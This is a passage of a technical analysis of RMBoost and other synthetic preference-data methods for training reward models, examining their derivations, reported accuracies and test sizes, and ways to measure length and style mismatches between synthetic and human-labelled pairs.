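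The argument against RLAIF assumes that label errors are unrelated to the responses. With a fixed error rate e, a share e + (1 − 2e)p of the recorded labels favours a response that a share p of people prefer. If e is below one half, this share is above 50% exactly when p is. A flexible reward model with enough data would therefore still rank the responses correctly, even though some values of β are very large. Errors that favour longer responses can reverse the ranking and matter most for style, but the fixed error rate excludes them.

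### Why the last factor does not cancel

To simplify their formulas for RLCD and RMBoost, Shen and colleagues drop the factor P(ℓ) / P_human(ℓ | x, a, b). They justify this by adding a copy of each example with the two responses swapped and the label reversed. Swapping makes the first response win in exactly half the examples, but it doesn't change how likely people are to prefer one particular response to another. If 95% of people prefer a to b, 95% still prefer a when it appears second.

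The omission matters because the simplified β can't distinguish a good editor from a useless one. Suppose that 95% of people prefer a to b, that the two labels are equally common, and that a would win half its comparisons with ordinary responses. When asked for a worse response, an ideal editor would in effect sample from the ordinary responses that lose to a, and when asked for a better one, from those that beat it. By Bayes' rule, it would write b 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 times as often as ordinary sampling in the first case and 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 times as often in the second. An editor that ignores the instruction would write another ordinary response in both cases.

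| Editor | Recorded label | Simplified β | Full β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | a is better | 1.9 | 1 |
| Ideal | b is better | 0.1 | 1 |
| Ignores the instruction | a is better | 1 | 0.53 |
| Ignores the instruction | b is better | 1 | 10 |

A simplified β near 1 doesn't show that the synthetic pairs are good training data. The second editor's labels are random, like coin tosses, but its simplified β is exactly 1 for every example. The ideal editor, which reproduces the human-labelled distribution, gets values far from 1.

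Another problem is that the first response's probability cancels only if the response comes from the same distribution in the synthetic and human-labelled data, but PaLM 2-L wrote Shen and colleagues' synthetic answers and a fine-tuned T5-large wrote those in QA Feedback. Prompting adds to the difference. For TL;DR, RMBoost's first prompt and RLCD's prompt for good responses both include a request for a good summary and descriptions of the same three aspects. In the derivation, this prompting counts as a shift for RLCD, but RMBoost's response counts as an ordinary sample, so part of RMBoost's theoretical advantage comes from counting the same prompt differently.

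### The reported match with real data

Shen and colleagues report two comparisons between their synthetic pairs and the real ones. In the first, the median β is closer to 1 for RMBoost than for RLCD. They plot the values for all three datasets and mention Gemini-Nano-1 as the reward model, but do not explain how they estimated β, even in the appendices.

The estimation method matters because the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. If each of 100 tokens is 5% more likely under one distribution than another, the whole response is about 132 times more likely. The plot's axis runs only from 0.1 to 1.5, so the values are probably not raw ratios of whole-response probabilities. They could be per-token averages, or estimates from a classifier that separates synthetic from real pairs, and the two would measure different things. It is also unclear whether the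 plot shows the full or the simplified β.

Even with a sound estimate, a median gives little information about the extremes. A dataset whose examples have β values of 0.2, 1 and 1.8 in equal numbers has a median of exactly 1, but it is much further from the human-labelled distribution than a dataset with values of 0.9, 0.9 and 1.2, whose median is 0.9.

Shen and colleagues also found that β covers a wider range for RMBoost than for RLCD, and took this as evidence of more diverse responses. But by their own analysis, a β far from 1 means that training gives the example too much or too little weight, so a wider range suggests more bias on some examples. The range also doesn't measure diversity, because an exact copy of the human-labelled distribution would have a β of 1 everywhere, however varied its responses were.

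The second comparison uses the length ratio, which doesn't require probability estimates. In a histogram for QA Feedback, the most common ratio is above 1 for both methods, so both tend to make the chosen response longer than the rejected one. Shen and colleagues describe RMBoost's distribution as closer to the real one and say this partly explains the method's success.

This histogram is the paper's most direct evidence for a match in the style of preference pairs, but the two methods' prompts differ on length. For QA Feedback, both methods show the model a human-written reference answer. RMBoost's first prompt also includes an instruction that the new answer should be "roughly of the same length as the reference response", while RLCD's prompts do not. The closer match could come from this instruction, from writing the second response in view of the first, or from both. Adding the instruction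 to RLCD's prompts would help separate these explanations. A histogram for TL;DR or UltraFeedback would also help, since RMBoost's prompts for those datasets do not mention length.

Shen and colleagues give no statistic for the distance between the histograms, so a reader can't tell how much closer RMBoost came or whether a different sample of pairs would give the same result. They also don't compare RLAIF or West-of-N on length, and length is the only style feature they examine.

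The prompts for UltraFeedback show why other features matter. One of their five aspects includes an instruction to end the response with the assistant's confidence as a percentage. A model asked for a worse response can leave this out, and RLCD's prompt for bad responses lists the omission as a fault. A reward model could then learn that responses ending in a percentage are better. Comparing lengths would not reveal this cue, since the percentage adds only a few tokens.

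To test whether the closer length match caused better results, a builder would have to change the match while keeping the method fixed. For example, they could select RMBoost pairs whose length ratios follow RLCD's distribution and train again on the same number of pairs. If the advantage over RLCD disappeared, length would be a plausible cause. Shen and colleagues did not run such a test.

### How well the reward models did

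In the main experiment, Shen and colleagues trained each reward model on real pairs, synthetic pairs, or a mixture of the two, and measured how often it agreed with the labels of held-out real pairs. They count UltraFeedback as real, although its labels come from GPT-4. The table gives accuracies in percent for the two Gemini models.

| Reward model and dataset | Real | RLCD | RMBoost | Real + RLCD | Real + RMBoost |
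|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-1, QA Feedback | 63.67 | 60.16 | 61.33 | 64.06 | 67.97 |
| Nano-1, UltraFeedback | 79.69 | 73.44 | 74.61 | 88.67 | 90.23 |
| Nano-1, TL;DR | 74.61 | 70.70 | 71.48 | 76.56 | 77.34 |
| Nano-2, QA Feedback | 67.58 | 61.33 | 60.55 | 66.80 | 68.36 |
| Nano-2, UltraFeedback | 92.97 | 79.69 | 79.30 | 93.75 | 94.14 |
| Nano-2, TL;DR | 80.47 | 73.83 | 73.44 | 81.26 | 82.81 |

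Training only on RMBoost's pairs gave lower accuracy than training on real pairs for all four reward models on all three datasets, by 2.3 to 17.6 percentage points. Each model's gap was widest on UltraFeedback.

Adding RMBoost pairs to real pairs raised accuracy in all twelve cases. The largest gain, for Nano-1 on UltraFeedback, was 10.5 points, but adding RLCD or West-of-N pairs also raised that model's accuracy by more than 8 points. Adding RLAIF pairs lowered accuracy in all twelve cases. This fits Shen and colleagues' claim that PaLM 2-L's judgments were noisy, though the noise could be of a kind that their derivation leaves out. They used mixtures that were 30% to 50% synthetic, and report that a synthetic-to-real ratio of seven to one can hurt.

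RMBoost's advantage over RLCD is clear only in the mixtures, where it did better in eleven cases and tied in one, with an average lead of about 1.3 points. On synthetic data alone, it did better in seven cases, tied in one and did worse in four, with an average lead of 0.5 points. Three of the four losses are the Nano-2 rows in the table.

The Nano-2 results are relevant to the claim about length because the synthetic pairs are the same whichever reward model is trained on them. On QA Feedback, the pairs with the better length match gave slightly higher accuracy than RLCD's pairs with Nano-1 and slightly lower accuracy with Nano-2. A closer match evidently doesn't guarantee a more accurate reward model, though both differences are so small that they could easily be due to chance.

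### How many pairs the test contained

The effect of chance depends on the number of test pairs. Shen and colleagues list 1,272 for QA Feedback, 4,239 for UltraFeedback and 83,629 for TL;DR, but their accuracies suggest far fewer. All 27 results for Nano-1 are multiples of 1/256 when rounded to the precision given, and so are 26 of the 27 for Nano-2, with the other off by 0.01 points. A random percentage with two decimals would match a multiple of 1/256 less than 3% of the time.

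Some of the QA Feedback figures also can't come from 1,272 pairs. One reported accuracy is 63.67%, but 809 correct answers would give 63.60% and 810 would give 63.68%. On 256 pairs, 163 correct answers give 63.67%. The most likely explanation is that the researchers scored 256 pairs per dataset, although they do not mention using a subset.

At an accuracy of 64%, the 95% margin of error is about 5.9 points with 256 pairs and 2.6 points with 1,272. With 256 pairs, RMBoost leads RLCD by three pairs for Nano-1 on synthetic data (157 against 154) and trails it by two for Nano-2 (155 against 157). These differences are too small to rank the two methods.

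The lead in the Nano-1 mixture is ten pairs (174 against 164). Both reward models presumably answered the same test pairs, so the strength of this evidence depends on how often only one of them was right. If that happened on 50 pairs, a lead of ten means a split of 30 to 20, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five. If the test had really used 1,272 pairs and the models had disagreed at the same rate, the same percentages would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

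The consistent results across the mixtures are better evidence than any single comparison. However, the twelve comparisons are not independent, because the four reward models share training data and were probably tested on the same pairs. A low-scoring sample of RLCD pairs, for example, would affect all four results for that dataset.

The Gemma 2B results have another irregularity. Of the 18 accuracies for the three other synthetic methods, 16 are multiples of 1/256, but none of RMBoost's six are. RMBoost's figures might be averages over several runs or come from a different number of test pairs. Until someone explains the difference, small leads in the Gemma rows deserve little weight.

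### Which parts of the method helped

Shen and colleagues tested three variants, with Nano-1 as the reward model. The results appear to come from mixtures of real and synthetic pairs, since the figures for the full method match those above.

| Variant | QA Feedback | UltraFeedback | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 67.97 | 90.23 | 77.34 |
| "Good" and "bad" in place of named aspects | 63.67 | 88.28 | 75.78 |
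| No final filter | 67.41 | 89.06 | 77.34 |
| Existing response as the chosen one | 68.75 | 89.45 | 79.30 |

Without the aspects, RMBoost gave the same accuracy on QA Feedback as real pairs alone and fell slightly behind RLCD on all three datasets. Writing the second response from the first was therefore not enough to beat RLCD. But the aspects alone can't explain the full method's lead, because the RLCD prompts in this study described the same aspects. The lead may come from combining the two, since RMBoost's model selects a few aspects to change and is given the response it has to change.

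Leaving out the filter lowered performance by only zero to about one percentage point, even though the filter had removed a quarter of the pairs. Probably either some of those pairs were correctly labelled or the reward model was robust to the errors.

In the last variant, a response from the fine-tuning data becomes the chosen response, and the model writes only a worse one. This saves a generation step and did better on two of the three datasets, but it risks introducing a style difference between the two responses. In QA Feedback and TL;DR, people wrote the fine-tuning responses, so every pair has a human-written chosen response and a machine-written rejected one. Any habit of the generating model then predicts the label. The higher accuracies don't rule out that the reward model learned such habits, because it can learn them along with something useful about quality.

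Pairs generated by GPT-4 gave higher accuracies than pairs generated by GPT-3.5 in all eight comparisons on QA Feedback and TL;DR. In the mixture for Nano-1 on QA Feedback, GPT-4's pairs raised accuracy from 63.67% to 66.02%, while GPT-3.5's lowered it to 63.28%. PaLM 2-L's pairs did better than either. Shen and colleagues did not report length ratios for the three generators, which would have given some early evidence on whether a closer match in length goes with a larger gain.

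### Selecting responses, and the cost

In a test closer to practical use, a fine-tuned model wrote nine responses to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. A larger Gemini Pro model then compared RMBoost's pick with the picks of reward models trained on the other synthetic data. RMBoost's pick won 60.3% to 80.2% of the comparisons, depending on the dataset and the rival method.

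These margins are much larger than the differences in accuracy, but they are limited as evidence because Shen and colleagues trained the judge on each dataset's original preference pairs, which the synthetic data were supposed to resemble. If the labels in those pairs favour longer answers, the judge's scores may too. A reward model with the same bias would then win more often without choosing better answers. The lengths of the selected responses would have helped to check this.

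The test also used the reward models only to select responses, not to train a policy, so the results don't show whether a policy would exploit a style cue over many rounds of training. Selecting from nine responses is a weaker test for such exploitation than selecting from 256, as the earlier best-of-n experiments on bold text and lists did.

RMBoost uses about 30% more tokens than RLCD, mainly because the second prompt includes the first response. If the filter removes 25% of RMBoost's pairs, each remaining pair takes about 1.7 times (1.30/0.75) as many tokens to generate as an unfiltered RLCD pair, not counting the filter's own calls. Since the filter added little accuracy, a builder with a limited budget could leave it out and have people check a sample of the labels instead.

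### Later versions of the idea

Later researchers have reused RMBoost's central step with newer models and different instructions. *RM-Distiller* (2026), a paper on training reward models with help from a generative language model, includes a prompt for reproducing RMBoost. This prompt tells the model to edit the given response so that the new one is more or less preferred on a few aspects of its choice, whereas the original prompt asked for "another response" that was worse. Editing probably keeps more of the first response's length and phrasing, so even a successful reproduction would not show that the original method matches human-labelled pairs in length.

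*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* makes the changes more specific. Gemini 2.0 Flash identifies five attributes that affect a response's quality, then writes upgraded and degraded versions of the response for each attribute. It also writes neutral pairs, meant to teach the reward model to ignore differences unrelated to quality. The procedure starts with about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs and, for each one, generates roughly ten pairs that target an attribute and about one neutral pair. Verification and filtering leave a training set about 3.5 times the size of the original.

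Targeting a named attribute makes it easier to see which change was supposed to decide the label, but other things can still change with it. An upgrade in completeness, for example, will usually add text, just as an upgrade in coverage does. Unlike RMBoost's filter, this one selects more informative examples using the confidence of a reward model trained only on the original pairs, so its choices may reflect any style bias in those pairs.

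If a method only improves responses and never worsens them, traces of the rewriting can reveal which response is preferred. In *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (2024), a model learns to turn its own answers into the better answers in its fine-tuning data. It trains only on cases where a scoring model rates the fine-tuning answer higher by a set margin. The model learns to improve answers but also, as the researchers acknowledge, to paraphrase them. If the improved answer is always the chosen one, the model's paraphrasing habits will predict the label. RMBoost protects against this simply by writing some second responses to be better than the first and others to be worse, provided that the two kinds are about equally common and the rewriting leaves similar traces in each.

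## Measuring the match in length

Shen and colleagues compared their length-ratio histograms by eye. A builder can measure the match numerically using only the label and the two lengths for each pair. A sensible order is to compare the lengths of all responses first, then how often the chosen response is longer, then the typical length difference, and finally the full distributions of the length ratio.

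### Why matching the pooled lengths is not enough

For the first check, the builder pools chosen and rejected responses and compares percentiles, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th, between the synthetic set and the reference set. An average alone can mislead because a few very long responses raise it. In the dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* analyses, chosen responses average 956 characters, but their median is 739 and the longest response has 10,991.

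This check shows whether the reward model will train on texts of the right lengths, but it gives no information about the labels, as four invented pairs illustrate.

| Pair | Chosen (tokens) | Rejected (tokens) | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled 1 | 100 | 120 | 0.83 |
| Human-labelled 2 | 120 | 100 | 1.20 |
| Synthetic 1 | 120 | 100 | 1.20 |
| Synthetic 2 | 120 | 100 | 1.20 |

Both datasets contain two responses of 100 tokens and two of 120, so every pooled measure of length is identical. But the chosen response is longer in half of the human-labelled pairs and in all of the synthetic ones. If larger datasets kept these proportions, a reward model that could detect only which response is longer would learn no length bonus from the human-labelled pairs. If it were trained on the synthetic pairs, its length bonus would keep growing throughout training, because every increase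 would lower the loss.

Comparing the lengths of chosen responses between datasets, and doing the same for rejected responses, would reveal this mismatch but can miss others. Suppose one dataset has pairs of 100/120, 120/140 and 140/100 tokens (chosen/rejected), and another has pairs of 120/100, 140/120 and 100/140. In both datasets, the chosen responses have lengths of 100, 120 and 140, the rejected responses have the same three lengths, and the average difference is zero. But the chosen response is longer in one of the three pairs in the first dataset and in two of the three in the second. The remaining measures therefore have to use the difference within each pair.

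### How often, and by how much

The share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer is the easiest of these measures to interpret, provided that the builder also reports how often it is shorter and how often the two responses are equal in length. Without the number of ties, a reader can't tell how strong the length cue in VaPR's pairs is. Counting each tie as half a win, as Curci and colleagues do when they define a feature's accuracy, gives the accuracy of guessing that the longer response was chosen.

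In this share, a response that is one token longer counts the same as one that is 500 tokens longer. This may be less of a weakness than it seems, because human win rates at different word-count gaps in *JudgmentBench* are consistent with judges responding more to which output is longer than to how much longer it is.

Still, large gaps in length are worth counting separately. *BA-DPO* (2026), a paper on correcting DPO for known biases, does this for MultiPref, a collection of human preference judgments. In 58.7% of the judgments, one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and the longer one won 73% of those. If length made no difference in the rest, the longer response would win about 63.5% of all judgments. A synthetic set could match that overall rate with a weaker preference for longer responses spread across all pairs.

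A high share also doesn't explain why the longer response won. To investigate, *JudgmentBench* generated new versions of the weaker outputs that were longer than the better ones, and asked returning annotators to judge the pairs again. In the original pairs, the better output was also the longer one and had won 70.3% of the time, 20.3 percentage points above an even split. The paper associates 13.3 of those points with length (95% confidence interval: 5.7 to 20.5). It cautions that this is not a pure measure of length bias, because longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and the new versions may also differ in quality.

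The median difference in length, chosen minus rejected, also shows the size of a typical gap. Its sign adds little, since it is positive whenever the chosen response is longer in more than half of the pairs. The builder should take the median of the differences, not the difference between the medians. In both three-pair datasets above, the chosen and rejected medians are 120 tokens, but the median differences are −20 and +20.

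### The logarithm of the length ratio

A difference of 20 tokens is large for a summary and trivial for an essay. The length ratio adjusts for this, but averaging it across pairs is misleading. If the chosen response is twice as long as the rejected one in one pair and half as long in another, the ratios are 2 and ½, and their average is 1.25. This wrongly suggests that chosen responses tend to be 25% longer. Even if the labels were assigned at random, the expected average would be above 1 whenever lengths differ.

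Taking logarithms solves the problem. With base 2,

log₂(2) = +1 and log₂(½) = −1,

so the two pairs cancel. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses just changes the sign. The average is also easy to interpret, because +1 corresponds to a doubling and +0.14 to responses about 10% longer. Empty responses have no usable ratio, so the builder should count and remove them first.

### Tokens, words and characters

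The unit can change which response counts as longer. Consider two invented sentences about the flea treatments from the earlier example:

- "The one that works may not be safe for my dogs." (11 words, 47 characters)
- "Effective tablet potentially causes neurological complications." (6 words, 63 characters)

The plain sentence has nearly twice as many words as the formal one but a quarter fewer characters. So if a generator writes its chosen responses in a more formal style, the length cue will be stronger when measured in characters than in words. Token counts depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because tokenizers divide rare words, numbers, code and formatting marks differently.

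Different units of length often agree on average. In the data of *Preference learning in shades of gray*, chosen responses are longer by an average of 2.87 words or 16 characters. That is about 5.6 characters per extra word, which is normal for English. But when two responses are nearly equal in length, which one is longer can still depend on the unit.

The reward model takes tokens as input, so the natural way to measure length is to use its own tokenizer on both datasets. Published lengths are harder to compare because Curci and colleagues count characters, *BA-DPO* counts words for its ratio, and *VaPR* counts tokens.

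### Two distances between distributions

Two datasets can have the same average log ratio but different spreads. Measuring the whole difference with a single number requires a distance between distributions, and two such distances are common.

Let F(t) be the share of human-labelled pairs with a log ratio of at most t, and G(t) the same share for synthetic pairs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between these two curves:

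D = max over t of |F(t) − G(t)|.

It ranges from 0 to 1. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the log ratios would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. In one dimension it compares quantiles, as Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, explain:

W = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| du,

where F⁻¹(u) is the log ratio below which a share u of the pairs falls. *Data-Space Validation of High-Dimensional Models by Comparing Sample Quantiles* (2024) gives formulas for estimating both distances from samples. When the samples are the same size, one can compute W by sorting both lists, matching them in order and averaging the absolute differences.

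The invented datasets below have four pairs each, and every rejected response has 100 tokens. The table gives the distances from the human-labelled set.

| Dataset | Chosen (tokens) | Log₂ ratios | Chosen longer (ties as half) | D | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled | 50, 100, 100, 200 | −1, 0, 0, 1 | 50% | – | – |
| Synthetic, one extreme pair | 50, 100, 100, 800 | −1, 0, 0, 3 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
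| Synthetic, all chosen 10% longer | 55, 110, 110, 220 | −0.86, 0.14, 0.14, 1.14 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

In the set with one extreme pair, only the last log ratio changes, from 1 to 3. Between those values F is 1 and G is 0.75, so D is 0.25, and W is 2/4 = 0.50. In the other synthetic set, every log ratio changes by 0.14, so W is 0.14. But at t = 0, F is 0.75 and G is 0.25, so D is 0.50.

The two distances therefore rank the synthetic sets in opposite orders. D does not measure how far a ratio has moved, so it would still be 0.25 if the extreme response had 8,000 tokens. W gives little weight to small shifts, even when they turn ties into wins for the longer response and raise its share from 50% to 75%. Those small shifts could matter more than one extreme pair for a reward model that might learn to prefer the longer response.

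Both distances also don't show the direction of the mismatch. Swapping chosen and rejected responses throughout the last dataset would leave D and W unchanged, because the human-labelled log ratios here are symmetric around zero. The builder should therefore also report the average log ratio.

D is the same for raw ratios as for their logarithms, but W is not. With raw ratios, the change from 2 to 8 in the extreme pair contributes 6/4 = 1.5 to W. An equal proportional change in the other direction, from ½ to ⅛, would contribute only 0.09.

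Even two random samples from one dataset will lie some distance apart, so D and W need a baseline. To get one from a permutation test, the builder pools the pairs from both datasets, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recomputes the distance, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. D also has a standard formula for the baseline, because its distribution under chance is the same for all continuous data. For W that distribution depends on the data, as *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) notes in its analysis of such a permutation test.

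The size of the distance matters more than whether the datasets pass the test. With 1,000 pairs per dataset, a D above about 0.061 is significant at the 5% level. With 50,000 pairs, the threshold is about 0.009, and a difference that small is unlikely to affect a reward model much.

### Checking each type of prompt

Like the gaps for boxed answers in maths and code, opposite gaps in length can cancel in the total. Suppose that each dataset has 1,000 mathematics pairs and 1,000 chat pairs, and that the chosen response is longer at these rates:

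| Prompts | Human-labelled | Synthetic | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 45% | 65% | +20 |
| Chat | 60% | 40% | −20 |
| All | 52.5% | 52.5% | 0 |

For both types, a reward model trained on the synthetic pairs could learn the opposite of what people chose. If the sizes of the differences balance too, D and W can also be zero overall.

Published averages can hide such differences. According to *VaPR*, the chosen response is longer in 24% of the pairs in the image dataset POVID. The share is 10% among pairs with short responses, typical of simple questions about an image, and 46% among pairs with long responses, typical of captions. *VaPR* does not report ties, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference is large.

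The totals can also differ when the rates for each type match. If the synthetic pairs had the human-labelled rates of 45% and 60%, but 80% of them were chat pairs, their total would be 57% instead of 52.5%. Giving each type the same weight in both datasets removes this difference. A builder who checks 20 types should also expect about one of them to show a significant gap by chance.

### How many pairs the comparison needs

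Suppose the chosen response is longer in 55% of sampled human-labelled pairs and 60% of sampled synthetic pairs. With n independent pairs from each dataset, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is approximately

0.05 ± 1.96 × √[(0.55 × 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.40) / n].

The last column below gives the chance that such an interval will exclude zero if the true shares are 55% and 60%.

| Pairs per dataset | 95% interval for the gap (percentage points) | Chance of detecting it |
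|---|---|---|
| 200 | −4.7 to 14.7 | 17% |
| 750 | 0.0 to 10.0 | 50% |
| 1,530 | 1.5 to 8.5 | 80% |
| 5,000 | 3.1 to 6.9 | Over 99% |

About 1,500 pairs per dataset is a reasonable minimum for detecting this gap, and a builder who wants the same precision for every type of prompt needs that many for each type. Generating more synthetic pairs can't make up for a small reference set, because with only 500 human-labelled pairs, the margin of error on the 55% alone is 4.4 points.

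The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but QA Feedback has six pairs per question, so 1,530 pairs may come from only 255 questions. The builder can account for this by resampling whole questions instead of single pairs when estimating the interval. The permutation test should also keep pairs from the same prompt together.

Failing to find a gap is weak evidence of a match. With 200 pairs per dataset, a true gap of 5 points would go undetected about five times in six. To claim a match, the builder should choose a tolerance in advance, such as 3 points, and check that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within it. Even if both observed shares were exactly 55%, passing this check would take more than 2,100 pairs per dataset.

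### A table to fill in

The builder can fill in the table below once for the whole dataset and once for each main type of prompt, using the same tokenizer throughout.

| Measure | Human-labelled | Synthetic | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of all lengths (tokens) | … | … | A gap means the reward model will train on shorter or longer texts than those in the reference set. |
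| Chosen longer / shorter / equal (%) | … | … | Count ties as half. A share further from 50% than in the reference set means a stronger length cue. |
| Median difference, chosen minus rejected (tokens) | … | … | If the shares match, a gap here means the typical difference is larger or smaller. |
| Average log₂ length ratio | … | … | Zero means no overall tendency, and +1 means chosen responses are typically twice as long. |
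| Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D | – | … | Compare it with shuffled data. A high D with a low W suggests many small shifts. |
| Wasserstein distance, W | – | … | Compare it with shuffled data. A high W with a low D suggests a few extreme pairs. |
| Largest gap in the share longer for any type of prompt (points, with interval) | – | … | A large gap here matters even if the totals match. |

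## Measuring the match in style beyond length

Length measures would detect only part of the problem in the synthetic flea-treatment pair. The chosen summary averages 12 words per sentence and the rejected one 6, while both human-labelled summaries average about 7. Even if a builder cut the chosen summary to the length of the rejected one, phrases such as "I would therefore be grateful" could still reveal the label. To find such differences across thousands of pairs, the builder has to measure style numerically.

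### Counted features

A short script can count the list items, headings, bold phrases and hedges such as "perhaps" or "may" in each response, and measure its average sentence length. The builder should divide most counts by the number of words, since raw counts partly measure length. A 600-word answer with six bold phrases uses bold at the same rate as a 100-word answer with one.

*Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language* (2026) measures style with Biber features, which are rates of grammatical constructions and word classes. Using only these rates, a linear classifier distinguished student reports from before the era of language models, expert writing and machine-generated text with 99.46% accuracy, and it mistook none of the student reports for machine text. Rates are less stable in short responses, where a single phrase can change them, so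 the method would probably do worse on TL;DR summaries.

Formatting alone can also identify a model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) took responses from five chat models, kept only the markdown elements, such as headings, bold text and bullet points, and replaced the rest with a placeholder. A classifier trained on what remained picked the right model 73.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

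Counts are useful mainly because a person can read them. If chosen responses have twice as many headings as rejected ones, the builder knows what to examine. But a script misses any habit that nobody thought to include. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, asked language models to name the source of a text and explain their answers. The explanations included details few people would think to list. GPT models tend to leave out the comma before the last item in a series, Claude models put spaces around dashes, and Gemini models mix curly and straight quotation marks.

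Counts also ignore function. "You may park here" gives permission, but a script would record "may" as a hedge.

### Style embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that similar texts end up close together. In most embeddings, texts are close together mainly when they are about the same thing. A style embedding should place texts in the same style close together, whatever their subject. Earlier style embeddings were trained on social media posts, on the assumption that two posts by one author share a style. But authors often return to the same subjects, so these embeddings partly captured subject matter.

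In *StyleDistance*, Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write training data that separates style from content. They chose 40 style features, including active voice, contractions, formal tone and emojis. For each feature, GPT-4 wrote 100 pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning, one with the feature and one with less of it or none. The prompts randomly varied the topic, tense, point of view and sentence type. Human annotators agreed with the intended labels 92% of the time.

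The researchers then combined these sentences into about 320,000 triplets. For active voice, the anchor might be an active sentence about a handbag, and the positive example an active sentence about tropical diseases. The negative example is a passive paraphrase of one of the two. If f is the embedding, training minimizes

max(0, ‖f(anchor) − f(positive)‖² − ‖f(anchor) − f(negative)‖² + 0.1).

The loss falls to zero once the negative example is at least 0.1 further from the anchor than the positive one, in squared distance. In half of the triplets, the negative example paraphrases the anchor, so training moves the anchor away from a sentence with the same meaning and toward one about something else. The main version of StyleDistance trains on equal parts of these triplets and the older author-based data.

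StyleDistance matched sentences by style 87% of the time on a test in which content gives no help. A harder test offers a choice between a sentence in the same style about a different subject and a sentence with the same content in a different style. StyleDistance picked out the one in the same style only 29% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The best earlier style embedding scored 22%, and RoBERTa, an ordinary language model, scored 5%. StyleDistance scored 72% on formality, but content outweighed style for the other four features in the test.

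This weakness matters less within a preference pair, because both responses answer the same prompt. A builder can subtract the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one and average the result over all pairs. If the average is close to zero for human-labelled pairs but clearly nonzero for synthetic ones, the chosen synthetic responses differ consistently in style from the rejected ones.

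The embedding doesn't show what that difference is, and it may miss differences in layout, because none of the 40 features concerns headings, lists or bold text and the GPT-4 sentences have at most 30 words. Counted features are better for measuring formatting.

### Likelihood under tuned language models

A language model gives each token a probability based on the text before it. Suppose a builder trains one copy of a small model on responses from the reference set and another copy on synthetic responses. For a new response of n tokens, the average

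(1/n) × Σ [log p_synthetic(token) − log p_human(token)]

is positive if the copy trained on synthetic text predicts the response better. Here p_human refers to the copy trained on the reference set.

*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee et al., 2026) uses this idea to identify which model family wrote a text. Its method, ATLAS, adds a small set of trainable weights for each family to a single frozen model and trains each set to predict only that family's text. It then attributes a new text to the family whose weights predict it best.

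A few unusual tokens can dominate a plain average. Suppose 99 tokens each favour the human-labelled set by 0.05, for a total of 4.95. If the 100th token is a rare word with a probability of 0.1 under the synthetic copy and 0.00001 under the human one, it contributes 9.2 in the other direction and reverses the result. ATLAS therefore limits how much any one token can contribute. In Ko and colleagues' comparison, this limit raised its accuracy from 78.2% to 82.8% on texts from new model versions.

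Likelihood can reflect habits that nobody has listed, including stock phrases and unusual word orders. It also reflects subject matter, so if only the reference set discusses dogs, a response about dogs will look human-labelled. Like an embedding, it gives a score without showing what produced it.

### How reliably classifiers can identify a model

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested how well a model can be identified from its writing. Sun and colleagues gave five chat models from 2024 the same prompts, then trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each model and tested it on 1,000 others. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models from different families on 799 prompts, using a simple classifier and several kinds of features. Ko and colleagues compared five model families and also tested ATLAS on model versions and kinds of text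 absent from its training data.

| Test | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five chat models, full text | 20% | 97.1% |
| Five chat models, after another model paraphrased the text | 20% | 91.4% |
| Eight models, structure and formatting only | 12.5% | 52.4% |
| Eight models, all features | 12.5% | 81.4% |
| Eight models, all features, after paraphrasing and removal of formatting and punctuation | 12.5% | 55.9% |
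| Five families, same versions as in training | 20% | 99.7% |
| Five families, new versions | 20% | 84.3% |
| Five families, new versions and new kinds of text | 20% | 74.3% |

Desai and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models and asked other models to name the source, with no list of candidates and no training examples. The best detector, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35.1% of texts from the other eight developers. It named the exact model in 10.7% of all cases.

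A builder should therefore expect a good classifier to distinguish synthetic responses from reference responses whenever different models wrote the two sets. Making them indistinguishable is unrealistic, even with paraphrasing.

Classifiers have more trouble telling closely related models apart. Modarres and colleagues separated two Llama models with 61% to 72% accuracy (chance was 50%). Sun and colleagues separated pairs of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with 63% to 86% accuracy. When the same model wrote both sets of responses with different sampling methods, accuracy never exceeded 60%. This favours procedures such as RLAIF, in which both responses come from one policy, over labels based on model size.

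How easily a model can be identified by its style also depends on the task. Modarres and colleagues' classifier identified the model behind 95% of answers that gave arguments or advice, but only 36% of rewrites and 39% of syntheses of given sources. Summarizing a Reddit post or answering from supplied passages also constrains what a model can write, so model-specific style may be weaker in TL;DR and QA Feedback than in open-ended chat.

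Adding models from more companies doesn't always add stylistic variety. The three best detectors in Desai and colleagues' study attributed at least 89% of texts from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. One possible reason is that these models learned from Claude's outputs, as Anthropic has alleged. A generator pool with Claude, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 may contain fewer distinct styles than models.

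### Two classifiers for two questions

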